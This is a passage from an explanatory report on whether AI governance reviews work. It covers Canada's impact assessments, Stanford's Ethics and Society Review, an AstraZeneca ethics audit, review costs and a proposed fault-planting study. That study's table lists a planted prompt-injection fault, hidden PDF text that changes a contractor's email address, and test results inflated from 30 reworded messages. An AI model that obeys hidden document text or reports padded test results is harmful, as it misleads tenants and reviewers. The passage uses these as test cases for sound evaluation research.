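The city also relies on its own agencies to report which AI tools they use, a weakness that state auditors raised in 2026. A city spokesperson replied that the latest annual report documented a record number of tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). The record could reflect either better reporting or wider use of AI.

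### How Canada changed its own rules

Bitar and colleagues found that Canada's directive did not specify when peer reviews should happen or require departments to publish them. A department could therefore launch a system before its review and keep any criticism private. Departments had published five impact assessments since April 2019, some after launch. A separate count for 2019–20 found more than 300 federal AI projects, though many would have been outside the directive, which then excluded internal services and systems from before April 2020. The Treasury Board Secretariat, which oversees the directive, had not disciplined anyone for breaking it.

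Canada has required departments to publish the impact assessment and at least a summary of the peer review before launching a system only since April 2023, with a transition period for existing systems (Government of Canada, *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, 2023). By August 2024, departments had published 22 assessments, nearly half of them for immigration systems, according to Kaye's *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*. Benoit Deshaies, one of the officials in charge of the scheme, told Kaye that the assessments had improved and were better when lawyers and subject experts worked on them with IT staff. He has an interest in the scheme's success, and Kaye gives no measure of the assessments' quality.

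Kaye's article also shows how outsiders can use a published assessment. Will Tao, an immigration lawyer who had criticised the process, was surprised to find an analysis by gender and age published with one assessment. It helped him and other lawyers learn that travel history and country of origin affect how the system categorises applicants. Lawyers who know this can ask better questions about a refusal, but Kaye does not report that anyone has overturned a refusal this way.

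Publishing assessments did not show whether departments were complying. The Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that a senior official sign a compliance report before each launch and that the Secretariat publish a yearly summary.

### Evidence that reviews change projects

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review provides more direct evidence of change. It covers proposals for AI research, and a large funding programme releases money only after researchers complete the review. The researchers write a page or more about their project's risks to society and how they will reduce them. At least two academics from different fields then comment and may ask for a revision.

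*ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the panel's first year, when it reviewed 41 proposals. The panel asked for revisions to all six large proposals and 10 of the 35 smaller ones. For 26 of the smaller proposals, it raised risks the researchers had not mentioned. It eventually supported all 41.

In a survey about the smaller projects, 58% of respondents said the process had influenced their design. Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review* page gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%. Twelve of the 35 projects did not respond, and if the process influenced none of them, the share would fall to about 38%. In interviews with 16 researchers, only four could name a concrete change they had made. One of the four described a large change, in which a team working on buildings made privacy its main research question. Another researcher said the panel's comments might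 have changed the project if the team had not already collected its data.

The study had no comparison group and did not record what researchers thought about ethics beforehand. Some had applied because they liked the idea of the review. But the survey could also understate the benefit. One engineer said the team spent two hours thinking up harmful uses for its technology because it didn't want to look careless in front of the panel. A count of the panel's comments would leave out anything the team fixed during those two hours.

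The changes that followed an ethics audit at AstraZeneca were mostly in how the company managed AI. In late 2021, an outside firm audited the drug company against the company's own ethics principles. The auditors examined its procedures and looked more closely at selected projects, asking open questions about how and why staff had built each system. Mökander and Floridi followed the company for 12 months, attending meetings and interviewing 18 people.

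The auditors did not test any models or review their code, data or outputs. AstraZeneca had no full inventory of its AI systems, so the auditors depended on the company's business areas to choose the projects. When they asked about one system's training data, an employee said he had tried and failed to get it from an outside partner. The audit could therefore check whether the company had sensible procedures and followed them, but not how its AI affected patients or staff.

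The approaching audit prompted managers to discuss the principles with their teams and gave business areas a reason to set up their own governance. Mökander and Floridi did not measure whether any AI system became safer. An AstraZeneca studentship funded Mökander's doctorate, which is a reason for caution, but the study includes findings the company may not have welcomed, such as that parts of the company still didn't know about the document explaining how to comply with the principles.

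### What reviews cost

The AstraZeneca audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 hours of work, or about four people working full-time. The company also had about four full-time staff coordinating AI governance in 2020 and 2021. Technical tests would have added to the work.

Mökander and Floridi cite a European Commission estimate that certifying a single system under the EU's AI Act would cost €16,800–23,000 on average, or 10–14% of the development cost. Critics consider this estimate too low. Mökander and Floridi also cite research finding that a software bug can cost up to 15 times as much to fix during testing as during design. This favours early reviews, but the figure is an upper limit and comes from ordinary software.

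The housing office can work out how much its review, which takes about 30 working days, would need to reduce risk to be worthwhile. If a serious failure would take 300 days of staff time to put right, the review would save as much time as it takes by reducing the chance of that failure by ten percentage points. A smaller reduction would be enough if the failure could also injure a tenant.

### Four objections

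Critics say that reviews turn into paperwork. *Pragmatic auditing* (Benbouzid, Plociennik et al., 2024) cites research showing that ethics guidelines have little influence on developers' decisions, mostly because they are too abstract. Stanford's panel had a similar problem when researchers named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely. The university changed the form to ask what they would do about each risk. This is a good remedy, and the housing office could go further by accepting only answers that someone can check. For example, a reviewer could ask for the results if the answer was "the surveyor will compare 60 short messages with the clerks' rankings by 1 May", but "staff will monitor fairness" is too vague to check.

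Reviewers can have leverage without the power to stop a project. Stanford's panel could only recommend rejection, and the funder made the final decision, but the panel had leverage because researchers needed the money. Among respondents whose proposals needed no revision, 37% said they would go through the process again only if they had to, so a voluntary review would probably lose many of them. Commercial reviewers can sometimes stop a launch, as OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra shows. As with change boards, a lack of rejections doesn't prove that a panel is weak. An organisation can learn more by recording what each project looked like before and after its review.

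Slow reviews may also lead staff to use unapproved tools. If the repairs agent is under review for six weeks, a busy clerk might start pasting tenants' messages into a free chatbot. Projects can also escape review if staff don't class them as AI. One AstraZeneca manager insisted "We are not doing any AI projects", only large-scale analytics with standard statistical techniques. Mökander and Floridi warn that a company that reviews only its own systems may send its sensitive projects to outside partners. To reduce the temptation to use outside chatbots, the housing office could offer clerks a drafting tool approved after a short review. It could also check whether visits to those chatbots rise while the agent is under review.

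The most serious objection is that organisations should spend the effort on monitoring after launch instead. The FCA and DORA results on ordinary software partly support this, since both link small, frequent releases with fewer failures. Real use also produces far more cases than a test. Suppose the repairs agent has a fault that affects one message in 1,000. A test of 300 messages would probably miss it, but the fault would affect about ten tenants in the first month of full use.

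Staff still have to notice those ten cases. If they check 200 random messages a month, they have an 18% chance of seeing the fault in a given month and a 70% chance within six months, by which time it will have affected about 60 tenants. Monitoring works better for faults that tenants notice and report, such as a plumber who never arrives. The office can reasonably leave faults of that kind mainly to monitoring if they are minor and reversible, but it should look for dangerous faults before launch, because the first missed gas leak could kill somebody.

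### Why avoided harm is hard to count

The public may hear about a fault that a review missed, as with the GPT-4o update, but nobody sees the accident that would have followed a bad launch if a review stops it. Companies also like to publicise problems their reviewers caught. Lam and colleagues note that most audits stay private, so outsiders cannot measure how well they work.

Comparing reviewed systems with unreviewed ones can also mislead, because organisations review their riskiest systems most thoroughly. Suppose reviews halve the share of high-risk systems that cause a serious incident, from 10% to 5%. If 1% of unreviewed low-risk systems cause one, the reviewed systems will look five times as dangerous, even though the reviews work.

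An organisation could avoid this bias by choosing at random which of its similar systems get a full review. But serious incidents are rare, so the experiment would have to be very large. If reviews cut the yearly incident rate from 4% to 2%, researchers would need about 1,140 systems in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few organisations have that many. An organisation would also struggle to justify withholding a full review from systems that could injure people.

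### A study that could answer part of the question

Researchers could learn more quickly by planting known faults in systems sent for review. They could make two working copies of each of ten AI systems, isolate the copies from real users, and plant the same four faults in both. One team would do a conventional IT review of one copy, and another team would do a full AI review of the other. Researchers would assign the teams at random and give them the same number of hours. Neither team would know how many faults to expect. Both would also review some copies without planted faults, so researchers could count false alarms.

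For the repairs agent, the four faults might be:

| Planted fault | What counts as catching it |
|---|---|
| The booking tool accepts dates in the past | A reviewer reports the bug |
| The agent ranks short messages too low | A reviewer measures the gap and identifies the tenants affected |
| Hidden text in a PDF can change a contractor's email address | A tester changes the address in the copy |
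| The 300 clean test results come from 30 reworded messages | A reviewer rejects the stated failure rate |

Suppose the conventional teams catch 12 of the 40 faults and the AI review teams catch 24. The difference is 30 percentage points, but with so few faults the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 51 points. Researchers should also count the faults that remain in the version the owner wants to launch, since a reported fault can still do harm if nobody fixes it.

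Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, and researchers cannot plant a kind of failure that nobody has imagined. They could partly solve this by asking developers for old versions of real systems whose faults were discovered only after launch. They would choose cases that had received little publicity and give reviewers the old version and the documents that existed at the time. If full reviews caught many more of these faults than conventional ones, that would be good evidence that full reviews could have prevented some real harm.
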